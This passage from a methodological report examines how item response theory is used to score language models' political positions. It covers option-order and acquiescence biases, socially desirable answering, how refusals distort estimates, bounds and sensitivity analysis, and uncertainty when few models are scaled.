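The base version of Mistral Nemo is a real example of a constant answerer. It always chose the first option when Aldahoul and colleagues asked it the survey questions. On the unbalanced quiz, reversing the options would move such a respondent from one side of the scale to the other. The tuned version is less extreme but still sensitive to option order. On the 2022 survey, its Fleiss' kappa across repetitions was 0.96 with a fixed order and 0.53 with shuffled options. The median model had a kappa of 0.88 with shuffled options, so most models' answers depended much less on order.

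### The Swiss No votes

Barmettler found similarly one-sided answers when language models voted on 48 Swiss referendums. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of them and Mistral Large on 40, while no other model's votes differed significantly from an even split. Grok rejected 21 of the 23 proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and 16 of the 17 where Yes was the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 18 and 15 of them, respectively.

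The table shows where these votes would place the two models if every proposal had a = 1 and b = 0 after keying.

| Votes used | Grok | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 23 progressive proposals | 2.35 | 1.28 |
| 17 conservative proposals | −2.77 | −2.01 |
| All 40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Grok would appear far to the right if scored on only the progressive proposals, and far to the left if scored on only the conservative ones. Its score on all 40 is near the centre, with a standard error of 0.32, and doesn't distinguish it from a respondent that weighs each proposal and comes out moderate.

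Barmettler interprets the pattern as aversion to change rather than a left-right bias. The votes rule out a strong left-right lean as the main cause. But a No normally leaves the law as it is, so the votes can't separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for the word "Nein". Rewording some questions so that a Yes keeps the current law would separate the two. A respondent that opposes most change has a kind of political disposition, but its place on a left-right scale depends on who proposes the changes.

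### Trait and response bias in 56 models

The most direct evidence on how much such habits matter comes from personality and risk questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality inventory, with each item in a fresh context, and compared the models with 20,993 people. The inventory mixes forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things"), with reverse-keyed items, where it indicates less ("I keep my cool").

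They assume that each answer combines the trait with a response bias that pushes every answer the same way. Let θ be the trait on the answer scale, m the midpoint of that scale and s the bias. Apart from noise, a respondent's average answers are

forward-keyed items: θ + s

reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + s

Half the difference between the averages gives θ − m, and half their sum gives m + s. For example, if a model averages 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, its trait estimate is 3.2 and its bias is 0.8. With only forward-keyed items, its trait score would have been 4.0.

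Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and a positive one means the opposite. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among language models. Across all five traits, the correlations were negative among people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positive among models (0.61 to 0.81). Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but leaving them out only lowered the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74.

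If trait and bias are unrelated and the noise averages out, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, where r is the correlation. Meyer and colleagues report shares of 81–90% for language models and 9–16% for people, which agree with this formula. Some models leaned towards the high end of the answer scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

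A high share can come from a large bias or a small spread in the trait, and here the models did cluster near the trait midpoint. The 81–90% therefore shows how little of the difference between models reflects personality, but it doesn't measure how badly each model answers. Among the 46 open models, bias declined only weakly with size, and not significantly for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

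Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 24 measures of risk preference, including choices between lotteries. A model that prefers the label "B" looks like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier lottery. Across the 29 instruments, they could predict how reliable the models' answers appeared almost entirely from the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias favor opposite answers. High internal consistency, which researchers often cite in support of a scale, may therefore come from a model's tendency to choose the same end of the answer range.

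None of these instruments is political, and the high agreement under shuffled options in the survey data suggests that the bias may matter less for plain policy questions. A researcher could run the same test on those questions by measuring how often each model supports right-wing proposals and how often it supports left-wing ones, then correlating the two rates across models. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the models differ more in how readily they say "support" than in their politics.

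### Is Llama 3.2 1B liberal?

Llama 3.2 1B was one of the five models that gave the same answer to every personality item. It is also one of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues place at the liberal end beside both legislators and justices. Its position may reflect how it chooses among answer options and have little to do with the bills and cases. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is stronger for the bills than for the cases.

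When the options stayed in the same order, Llama's answers were fairly repeatable, with a kappa of 0.63 on bills and 0.88 on the 2022 survey. When the order changed, kappa fell to −0.10 and −0.01. Random answers would have scored about zero in both tests, so the drop suggests that Llama tended to choose options by their position in the list. The bill prompt lists "Yay" first, so a tendency to choose the first option would produce mostly Yay votes.

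A respondent that always votes Yay tends to side with whichever party controls the agenda. Republicans controlled the House in the 118th Congress, which could explain why Llama 3.2 looked Republican-leaning on that Congress's bills. The larger set of votes since 2007 includes years of Democratic control, so always voting Yay could produce a different position there. Whether that position would be at the liberal end depends on the mix of votes.

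The court cases fit the hypothesis less well, because Llama's kappa with shuffled options was 0.96. That rules out a strong preference for whichever answer comes first. It doesn't rule out a preference for a label such as "Side A", if each label stayed with the same answer when the order changed. Llama's position relative to the justices also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, with 59 cases from one term, Llama was the most conservative model, slightly to the right of Brett Kavanaugh. In the revision, with 1,749 cases, it is to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. A respondent that ignores content could easily move that far when the cases change, but the scaling method and the permitted answers changed as well.

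Researchers could test the hypothesis by reversing the options for every bill, swapping the contents of Side A and Side B for every case, and scoring each version separately. They could also use the item parameters already estimated to score artificial respondents that always answer "Yay" or always answer "Side A". If Llama scores close to one of these respondents and moves when the options change, its position is weak evidence of its politics. If it stays at the liberal end in every version, the hypothesis is wrong. Aldahoul and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B and three other models out of their topic-by-topic survey results because of refusals, instability or order bias, and the same caution would make sense for the other two scales.

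### Socially desirable answers

Reversing statements or shuffling options doesn't remove social desirability, because the respectable answer stays respectable wherever it appears. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) asked nine language models to answer a personality questionnaire as each of 50 invented people with known trait profiles. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The shift in estimated traits between the two conditions measures how much a respondent can improve its image on the questionnaire.

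One version of the questionnaire used ordinary ratings of 60 statements. The other arranged the same statements in 30 pairs, with a seven-point scale for indicating which of the two was more accurate. The researchers had two language models rate how desirable each statement was, then paired statements that reflected different traits but had nearly equal ratings. Ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale, so neither statement would make an obviously better impression.

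All nine models shifted strongly towards desirable answers on the ordinary ratings. The matched pairs reduced this shift substantially, and the estimates still largely recovered the invented people's profiles. The balance between reducing the shift and recovering the profiles varied by model.

The experiment measures faking on request, which may differ from the desirability bias in a model's ordinary answers. If a model already gives the most respectable answers when told to be honest, it can't shift much further and will look unbiased. The effect size is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across the invented people, so a small but very consistent shift can produce a large effect. For example, an average shift of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect of 2.

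Paired statements also need a suitable scoring model. If the researcher just counts choices, every respondent has the same total to divide among the five traits, so someone high on all five looks the same as someone low on all five. Okada and colleagues avoid this by giving each statement a utility equal to its discrimination times the respondent's trait, and modelling the answer using the difference between the two utilities. In a political version with one left-right dimension, the answer to a pair with discriminations a₁ and a₂ would depend on the respondent's position θ only through (a₂ − a₁)θ, so two right-wing statements with equal discriminations would provide no information about that position. A better pair would match a left-wing and a right-wing statement that sound equally reasonable, such as "the state should fund better hospitals" and "people should keep more of what they earn".

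### Finding dependent items

The usual diagnostic is Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals across respondents. After fitting the 2PL, the researcher computes each residual as the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the predicted probability of a yes. If that probability is 0.72, a yes has a residual of 0.28 and a no has a residual of −0.72. Q3 is 1 for exact duplicates. For independent items it is slightly below zero, about −0.02 in a survey of 46 questions, because the respondents' positions were estimated from the same answers.

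A common rule is to flag pairs of items with Q3 above 0.2. With 41 language models, however, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.16. A survey of 46 questions has 1,035 pairs, so the rule would flag about 85 of them even if local independence held. Researchers would have to raise the threshold to about 0.47 to expect only one false alarm, and they would then miss moderate dependence.

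Q3 also misses a bias that affects every item in the same direction. If yes is always the right-wing answer, the 2PL counts acquiescence as part of θ, and the residuals show no sign of it. When items are keyed both ways, acquiescence makes residuals correlate positively between items keyed the same way and negatively between items keyed in opposite directions.

A researcher can also ask a language model a question in a fresh conversation, ask it again in a new conversation after a different question, and compare the answers over many runs. The difference between the two conditions measures how much the earlier exchange influences the later answer, whatever the model's position on the scale. This experiment is impossible with people because they remember being asked the first time.

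### What the remedies can repair

Researchers can address some of this dependence when they design the study. Contreras put every item in a fresh conversation and worded about half of them in reverse. Researchers can also shuffle the answer options. Removing near-duplicate items before fitting a model helps too, because no statistical correction can extract new information from a repeated question.

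Balanced keying makes a respondent that always gives the same answer look like a centrist, and shuffling the options makes one that always picks the first option look as if it answers at random. Neither method recovers the respondent's views. Suppose all items have a = 1 and b = 0, and a language model with a position of −1 ignores the content of half of them and picks the first option. With shuffled options, it gives right-wing answers 38% of the time instead of 27%, and its score is −0.47. Shuffling removes the directional error but pulls the score towards the middle of the items. Researchers should therefore report both the model's position and how often its answers change when the options are reordered.

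Other remedies add terms to the statistical model. A testlet is a group of related items, such as several questions on abortion funding. A testlet model is a simpler version of the bifactor model, in which the topic position, here γ, has the same discrimination as the overall position:

log-odds of yes = a(θ + γ − b)

The answers within a testlet then count as partly repeated evidence, so the standard error of θ grows. But a few dozen language models provide little information about how much γ varies.

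For acquiescence or a habit of saying no, the extra term applies to every item:

log-odds of yes = a(θ − b) + s

The discrimination a is positive when yes is the right-wing answer and negative when it is the left-wing one. The term s is the respondent's general readiness to say yes. In the Swiss example, with discriminations of 1 and −1 and b = 0, Grok's log-odds of a yes are θ + s on conservative proposals and −θ + s on progressive ones. The log-odds calculated from its votes are −2.77 and −2.35, respectively, so s is −2.56 and θ is −0.21. For Mistral, s is −1.65 and θ is −0.37.

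Adding s moves Grok from slightly right of centre to slightly left, because the simpler model counted Grok's extra No votes on progressive proposals as right-wing. The standard error of θ rises from 0.32 to 0.63, so neither score shows which side of the centre Grok is on. Its 40 votes provide clear evidence that it tends to vote No, but very little evidence of whether it leans left or right.

This correction needs items keyed in both directions. If every item had a = 1, adding one to θ and subtracting one from s would leave every probability unchanged, so position couldn't be separated from habit. Even with balanced items, the same value of s could come from caution about change, a preference for a word or a preference for a place in the list. Distinguishing these causes requires changing the questions.

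## Refusals, hedges and neutral answers

Grok answered all 48 Swiss referendum questions, nearly always with No. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of them when given only the short German summaries, so Barmettler left it out of the voting analysis. A refusal leaves an empty cell in the response matrix. The 2PL can still estimate a position by multiplying the probabilities of the answers a respondent did give. But that estimate can be badly wrong if the respondent's position, or the answer it would have given, affects whether it answers.

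### Five kinds of non-answer

Suppose a researcher asks language models whether the government should cut unemployment benefit by 10%. None of the invented replies below takes a side.

| Kind | Example reply | When it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't take positions on political questions." | Under any prompt |
| Hedge | "It would save money but hurt poor families, so it depends on your priorities." | Mostly when the model can write freely |
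| Chosen midpoint | "Neither agree nor disagree" | When the scale has a middle option |
| Abstention | "Abstain" | When the prompt offers it as a vote |
| Unparseable reply | "Benefits need reform." | When the researcher's software can't match the reply to an option |

When a researcher offers a midpoint or an abstention as an answer, a statistical model can treat it as a step between no and yes. On a graded response item with discrimination 1.5 and thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, a respondent at 0 chooses the middle option 36% of the time and a respondent at 2 chooses it 7% of the time. Ten middle answers to such items are therefore almost nine million times more probable at 0 than at 2. If those ten replies were refusals that a content filter triggered, they would contain no information about left and right, but coding them as midpoints would make them count as very strong evidence of centrism.

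Even a chosen midpoint can be ambiguous. Wachter and colleagues cite research on human respondents to argue that a middle category isn't equivalent to an explicit option not to answer. An abstention can also have several causes. *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information*, a study of American state legislatures, explains whether legislators vote by their willingness and ability to be in the chamber and to work out the best position. For a language model, a failed connection can leave a missing entry in the response matrix, just as a legislator's absence does.

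Studies often merge several kinds of non-answer. Barmettler codes ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies to the referendum questions as refusals. Wachter and colleagues let models write freely, then use another language model to sort each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". This scheme has no neutral category, so a balanced essay has to be coded as a non-answer or a mild opinion.

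Shao and colleagues put refusals, replies that an item doesn't apply to an AI, and unusable output into a single "NA" category. They also capped replies at 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which can cut off a hedged reply before it reaches a conclusion. They retried unusable replies, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. Under this rule, a model that refuses a question 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, still ends up with an answer 41% of the time. That answer then counts as much as one another model gives on the first attempt. Researchers can keep this information by recording the kind of non-answer and the number of attempts.

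### When missing answers are safe to ignore

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which answers can go missing.

Answers are missing completely at random if the chance that an answer is missing is unrelated to any of the answers or to the respondent's position. For example, a network fault might lose 5% of replies at random. Such gaps make the estimated positions less precise but don't bias them.

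Answers are missing at random if, given the recorded answers, the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on what that answer would have been. For example, a researcher might ask detailed questions about abortion law only of models that supported some restriction in an opening question. The models that were not asked differ politically from the others, but their detailed answers are missing at random because the opening answer, which determined whether they were asked, is in the matrix.

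Missing answers are non-ignorable if, even after accounting for the recorded answers, the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been or on the model's position on the scale. For example, a language model might answer when its response would oppose a right-wing proposal and refuse when its response would support one.

*A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) calls missing answers ignorable if they are missing at random and the parameters that govern which answers are missing are distinct from those that govern the answers themselves. Maximum likelihood can then use the recorded answers alone. The paper's example of non-ignorable missing answers comes from an exam that penalises wrong answers more than blanks. Candidates skip questions they expect to get wrong, so the blanks are evidence about their ability.

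Missing answers can be highly systematic and still be ignorable. If a model refuses every item that mentions abortion, regardless of what it would have answered, whether an answer is missing depends only on the item's content, which the researcher knows. On a one-dimensional scale, these refusals only make the estimate of the model's position less precise. If views on abortion form a separate dimension, the estimate will reflect the model's answers on the other topics.

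Shao and colleagues found that the share of items coded NA, meaning refusals and other non-answers, ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. All nine models had more NA items in English than in Chinese. A classifier given only the pattern of NA items could tell which model had produced a run 67–78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so the answers are not missing completely at random across the whole matrix. The gaps could still be ignorable, because each model could have its own list of items to avoid and still treat both sides of every issue alike.

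### Four refusals on ten items

Suppose a quiz has ten items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and yes is always the right-wing answer. If a language model answered every item, it would say yes to five and no to five, so its position would be 0. But it refuses four of the items it would have said yes to, leaving one yes, five noes and four missing answers.

| Treatment of the four refusals | Assumed answers to the refused items | Position | Reported standard error |
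|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Same split as the answered items | ln(1/5) = −1.61 | 1.10 |
| Score each as half a yes | Two yes, two no | ln(3/7) = −0.85 | 0.69 |
| Score each as no | Four no | ln(1/9) = −2.20 | 1.05 |
| Score each as yes | Four yes | ln(5/5) = 0 | 0.63 |

Only the last treatment gives the right position, and a researcher who sees just the six answers cannot tell that it does. Dropping the refusals puts a centrist well to the left, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Scoring each refusal as one half gives a smaller error in position, but the reported standard error is too small because the calculation treats four invented answers as data.

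As with the quiz of mixed topics, adding items would shrink the standard error (to 0.35 with 100 items) but would not reduce the error in the estimate. If the model had instead refused two yes items and two no items out of the original ten, dropping them would have left the estimate at 0 and only raised the standard error from 0.63 to 0.82.

The error from dropping refusals has a simple formula. Let r₁ be the share of would-be yes answers that the model actually gives, and r₀ the same share for would-be noes. Among the answered items, the odds of a yes are the original odds multiplied by r₁/r₀, so

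log-odds of yes, if answered = a(θ − b) + ln(r₁/r₀)

In the example, r₁ is 1/5 and r₀ is 1, so the added term is ln(1/5) = −1.61, which accounts for the whole error. This term has the same form as s, the readiness to say yes, in the correction for acquiescence, so answers alone can't distinguish a model that withholds yes answers from one that habitually says no.

Balanced keying helps when a model withholds yes answers regardless of their political direction, because the errors on items keyed in opposite directions cancel. It doesn't help when the model withholds right-wing answers, whether yes or no, because those errors all shift the score in the same direction.

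Half-scoring also puts a model that refuses all ten items exactly at the items' location, as the balanced quiz did with a respondent that always says yes.

### Wachter and colleagues' two-stage model

Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements on economic and social policy, which eight experts and peers reviewed. They designed their analysis around refusal. The first stage uses a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to predict whether a language model gives a non-answer. The second stage fits a generalized partial credit model to the remaining replies, which have four levels from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The table shows how often each of the six language models declined to answer and how many of the 105 items that leaves in an average run.

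| Model | Non-answers | Answers per run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, untuned | 92.55% | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, left-tuned | 0.42% | 104.6 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, right-tuned | 1.66% | 103.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 55.02% | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, left-tuned | 3.54% | 101.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, right-tuned | 12.56% | 91.8 |

The formula for the first stage contains an error. In this report's notation, it reads

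chance of a non-answer = e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 − e^(a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, this formula gives a probability of −1.58 for a respondent one unit above b and is undefined at b, where the denominator is zero. The denominator should have a plus sign, which gives 0.73 one unit above b and 0.50 at b. The second-stage formula has the same minus sign. It also gives the probability of choosing an option from among the previous option and all those above it, whereas the partial credit model compares only two neighbouring options. Both formulas are the same in Wachter and colleagues' preprint and in the published paper. The mistakes are probably only in the text, because mirt, the software they used, has the standard versions.

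The first-stage θ measures how readily a model declines to answer, although Wachter and colleagues call it a score for "ideological bias". The left-tuned and right-tuned versions of ChatGPT get similar scores despite their opposite politics, because both answer nearly everything. The score therefore doesn't show which side a model takes, but a researcher could use it, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, to check whether fine-tuning has removed a model's reluctance to take sides.

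The direction comes from the second stage, where untuned ChatGPT's position is estimated from about eight answers per run. If eight yes/no items with a = 1 were all located at a model's position, the standard error would be 0.71, compared with 0.20 for 105 such items. Four-level answers provide somewhat more information, but eight are still too few to place a model precisely. Repeating the questionnaire 105 times raises the total to about 820 answers but doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered the items it avoids.

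As in the three-item test, a prior pulls a model's position towards 0 when the model has answered few items. With a standard normal prior, two right-wing and six left-wing answers to items with a = 1 and b = 0 give a position of −0.68, while 105 answers in the same proportions give −1.05. If the second-stage scores use mirt's default prior, a model that refuses most items will tend to score near the centre partly because of its refusals.

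The second stage also assumes that refusal is ignorable. It fits a separate θ to the answered items and uses nothing from the first stage, so in the ten-item example it gives the same result as dropping the refusals. Wachter and colleagues report avoidance and political direction separately, which is better than counting refusals as neutral opinions. But reporting the refusal rate doesn't correct the estimated position for selective refusal.

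In these data, models nearer the centre refuse more. The four tuned models answer nearly everything, while the two untuned models, which score between them, refuse most. The tuned models' partisan system prompts may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, the refusals carry information about a model's position that the second stage does not use.

Wachter and colleagues argue that off-the-shelf models are less biased than reported, partly because ChatGPT refuses to answer some questions. This fairly describes what users encounter, because a model that declines nine out of ten political questions rarely gives them a partisan answer. But refusals don't show how partisan the model's remaining answers are, or how it would respond to a prompt that it doesn't refuse.

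### Filling in, leaving out and forcing an answer

Other studies fill in non-answers, exclude models that give many of them, or don't allow them. The Swiss questionnaire study does the first two. Its answers run from 0 for no to 100 for yes, with 25 and 75 for the weaker versions. Barmettler fills each gap with 50, which politicians and models could not choose. A 50 isn't necessarily neutral either. On a question where the average politician scores 80, it is a fairly negative answer and moves the model away from the average.

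Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 84% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 25.4%, or 17 of 67. A model that refused 16 would have stayed in the study, with those 16 answers filled in as 50. The finding of a shared centre-left position therefore applies only to models that answered at least three quarters of the questions.

As a check, Barmettler refilled all the gaps with 0, then with 25, 75 and 100. The models as a group remained significantly displaced from the centre of parliament each time. This supports the finding but doesn't test the worst case, because yes is the left-wing answer to some questions and the right-wing answer to others. If a model has ten gaps, five of each kind, filling them all with 100 adds five left-wing and five right-wing answers, which roughly cancel. A stricter check would fill every gap with the most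 right-wing answer to that question, then repeat the test with the most left-wing one.

Aldahoul and colleagues allowed "Neither" as an answer to court cases. Their plot of models and justices omits the eight of 40 models that chose it on more than half of the cases. Those eight were still in the matrix used to estimate the scale, so their answers could affect the case parameters and therefore the position of every model and justice. If models that often choose "Neither" tend to have different positions from the others, the plot also misrepresents the range of model positions. Showing all 40 models with their standard errors, and marking the eight, would have let readers judge whether the omission matters.

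For the survey questions, Aldahoul and colleagues asked for a single word, "support" or "oppose". Forcing a choice leaves few missing answers, but it changes what the answers measure. Their tests of other prompts show that whether a model takes a side can depend heavily on the wording. When they compared the original voter prompt with one that dropped the voter role, GPT-4o took a side under both prompts on 98% of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 36%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on none.

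Changing the prompt can affect whether a model answers more than it affects which side the model takes. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreement between answers given with and without an assigned role was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa when refusals counted as a third kind of answer. On the 76% of questions where the model took a side both times, kappa was 0.87. When Claude 4.5 Haiku was told to answer as a language model, kappa was 0.53 overall and 0.80 on the questions where it took a side both times. Most of the instability in these two models came from changes in whether they answered, although the questions they continued to answer may have been those on which their view was clearest.

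The results raise a problem with calling a refused answer "missing". An absent senator has a view that attendance would have revealed, but a language model that declines under one prompt and picks a side under another has given two replies to two prompts, and neither is the hidden true answer. Wachter and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues, who found that models gave substantively different answers when forced to use a four-point scale than when writing freely. If a model that is forced to choose picks whichever option comes first, forcing it replaces a refusal with noise or an option-order effect.

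The researcher has to decide which position to estimate. One option is the position a model expresses when it answers. Refusals then aren't missing data, although the answered items may cover an unusual selection of topics. Another option is the position the model would express if it had to answer everything, which requires a forced-choice prompt or assumptions about the refused items. A researcher interested in what users read would choose the first, and one who plans to use a model for yes/no decisions would choose the second.

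### Modelling answering and choosing together

Political scientists face the same problem with abstentions. Rosas and Shomer, in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics*, note that both NOMINATE and the Bayesian model of Clinton and colleagues assume that the process behind abstentions is ignorable. They extended the item response model to analyse abstaining and voting together, and applied it to two assemblies where earlier research gave reason to doubt that assumption. Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015), in *No News Is News*, developed the approach further with a model of competing principals. A legislator whose party leaders and voters want different things may abstain to avoid offending either, so the abstention is evidence of the pressures on that legislator. A language model may be in a comparable position if the user demands an opinion and its developer trained it not to give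 one.

The simplest joint models add a second trait, η, for readiness to answer:

log-odds of answering = η − d

log-odds of yes, if answered = a(θ − b)

Here d measures how strongly an item deters respondents from answering. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* describes a related method that adds a column to the response matrix for each item to record whether the respondent answered it. These added columns help estimate η, and because η and θ are correlated, they also affect the estimated position.

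Suppose that η and θ both have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of 0.5, so that right-wing respondents tend to answer more readily. A respondent two standard deviations below average in readiness then has an expected position of −1 before we look at its answers. If it answers eight items with a = 1 and b = 0, and its answers are split evenly between the two sides, the joint model places it at −0.40, while a model that ignores refusals places it at 0. With 80 answers split the same way, the joint estimate would be −0.06, because the answers outweigh the information from the refusals.

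Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, use a correlation of this kind between ability and a tendency to leave items unanswered. They also distinguish questions a candidate skips from those at the end of a test that the candidate never reaches. This distinction would matter for a language model that answers a long questionnaire in a single reply and hits the length limit partway through. In their simulations, the model recovered the parameters better than deleting incomplete cases did. When the simulated gaps were non-ignorable, it also fitted better than a model that ignored them. The simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often real data meet those assumptions.

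For language models, a linear correlation could entirely miss how readiness to answer depends on position. In Wachter and colleagues' data, the models at both ends of the scale answer readily and those in the middle refuse. If a left-tuned and a right-tuned model are equally far from the centre and equally ready to answer, the correlation between position and readiness is exactly zero. A joint model would then treat refusal as unrelated to position, although the refusal rate is quite a good indicator of which models are near the centre. Letting readiness depend on distance from the centre would capture this pattern, but the researcher has to think of doing so in advance. With only a few dozen models, any estimate of this relation would also be very uncertain.

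An item response tree, or IRTree, splits each reply into a series of decisions. For a four-level question, these are whether to take a side, which side to take, and how strongly. If the probabilities are 0.6 for taking a side, 0.7 for agreeing and 0.5 for doing so strongly, the probability of "strongly agree" is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. Each decision can have its own 2PL model and its own trait. Adding an earlier decision about whether to engage with the question would separate refusals from hedges.

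Wachter and colleagues' procedure is in effect a tree model in which the trait behind refusals is unrelated to the trait behind answers. The likelihood then splits into one part for refusals and another for answers, so fitting the two stages separately gives the same estimates as fitting them together. If the traits are correlated, only a joint fit uses that correlation.

### Why the data can't settle the matter

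Neither kind of statistical model covers the ten-item example. Both assume that, once we know a respondent's traits, whether it answers an item is unrelated to the answer it would have given. In the example, the answer the language model would have given determined whether it refused. A researcher could add that answer to the equation for refusal, but it is missing whenever the language model refuses.

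The table gives three explanations of the same results, again for items with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Explanation | Position | Answers if it would say yes | Answers if it would say no | Observed yes | Observed no | Observed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random | −1.61 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Withholds yeses | 0 | 20% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Withholds noes | −2.20 | 100% | 56% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

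The last three columns are identical, so adding more items of this kind could not show which explanation is correct. A statistical model may still produce an estimate, but the choice between explanations then depends on its assumptions, such as those about the shape of the response functions or the distribution of positions. Comparing models by fit doesn't solve the problem, since models with very different implications can fit equally well. Rosas and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds whether to model nonresponse.

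### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A researcher can avoid these assumptions by reporting bounds, which give the range of positions the missing answers allow. The researcher scores all the refusals as left-wing answers to get one bound, then as right-wing answers to get the other. In the ten-item example, the range is −2.20 to 0. This range accounts only for the missing answers, not for sampling error. Including sampling error, by using the lower end of the 95% interval for −2.20 and the upper end of the 95% interval for 0, widens the range to between −4.3 and 1.2.

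The usefulness of the bounds depends mainly on the refusal rate. In a hypothetical questionnaire with 105 yes/no items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, a model that split its answers evenly would have bounds of ±0.25 if it refused 13 items, as in an average run of right-tuned Llama. The bounds would be ±1.24 with 58 refusals, as for untuned Llama, and ±3.23 with 97, as for untuned ChatGPT. With bounds as wide as ±3.23, the answers place almost no limit on where the model would stand if it answered everything.

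Wide bounds can still support a particular conclusion. Mistral Large voted Yes on 17% of the Swiss referendums in German. In Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages, it refused 42% of the questions and voted Yes on 82% of the rest, or about 23 of 28. Barmettler notes that the rate would fall to about 48% if all the refusals were No votes. It would be about 90% if they were all Yes votes. The lowest possible figure is nearly three times the German one, so the refusals can't explain the difference between the languages. The claim that Mistral becomes a "Ja-voter" in Romansh is less certain, because 48% is close to an even split.

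Sensitivity analysis covers the ground between a single assumption and the full bounds. The researcher chooses several plausible values for the ratio r₁/r₀, which is 1 if the model is equally ready to give either answer, and subtracts its logarithm from the position based on the answered items. (If the discrimination isn't 1, the logarithm has to be divided by it.)

| Ratio r₁/r₀ | Meaning | Corrected position |
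|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | All the refused answers would have been no | −2.20 |
| 1 | Refusal doesn't depend on the answer | −1.61 |
| 0.5 | The model is half as ready to give a yes as a no | −0.92 |
| 0.2 | All the refused answers would have been yes | 0 |

The second row is for readers who doubt that the model withholds yes answers, and the third is for those who suspect it does so moderately. The table also shows how strong the selection must be to overturn a conclusion. Here the point estimate stays left of centre unless the model is at least five times as ready to give a no as a yes.

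Researchers can't observe the ratio, but they can collect evidence about it from language models that would be hard to get from legislators. They can write each proposal in two mirror-image versions, such as raising and lowering a tax by the same amount, and compare how often a model refuses each. They can also ask the refused items again under a forced-choice prompt, reversing the order of the options. If most of the forced answers are right-wing while the voluntary answers are mostly left-wing, a ratio below 1 is more plausible than a ratio of 1. For a fair comparison, researchers should also use the forced-choice prompt on the items the model answered voluntarily, because the prompt itself may shift answers to the right.

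## How uncertain positions are when only a few models are scaled

A language model's estimated position is uncertain even if the model answers every question, and part of that uncertainty depends on how many other respondents the study includes. The usual standard error of θ treats the item parameters as known. That is a reasonable approximation for a chamber of 435 legislators, where each bill's a and b are estimated from hundreds of votes. In a study of six or 40 language models, each question's a and b are estimated from at most six or 40 answers, and adding questions does not change that.

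### Many items, few answers to each

The table gives the standard errors of an item's two parameters, a = 1.5 and b = 0, assuming the respondents' positions are known and evenly spaced from −1.5 to 1.5.

| Respondents | Standard error of a | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 41 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 435 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With six respondents, a rough 95% interval for the item's discrimination, a, runs from −0.9 to 3.9, so the answers don't establish which side of the item is right-wing.

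Wachter and colleagues put 105 statements to six models. If we reduce each answer to yes or no and take one run per model, the response matrix has 630 cells. The 2PL has six positions and 210 item parameters to estimate. Fixing the scale's zero and unit removes two of these, which leaves 214 free parameters and fewer than three answers per parameter. Adding statements would barely help, because each one adds six answers and two parameters, so the ratio can never exceed three. For comparison, the 105th Senate supplied about 46 votes per parameter.

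In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu varied the numbers of respondents and items between 25 and 1,000. Error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of respondents, and error in the positions fell with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in the item parameters therefore takes four times as many models.

The distribution of the models' positions can cause problems, as can the small number of models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that data on AI systems often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which the standard estimation tools were built. For example, of Wachter and colleagues' six models, two lean left by design, two lean right and two lie between, which is very different from the bell curve that their software assumes by default.

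### Items that split the models perfectly

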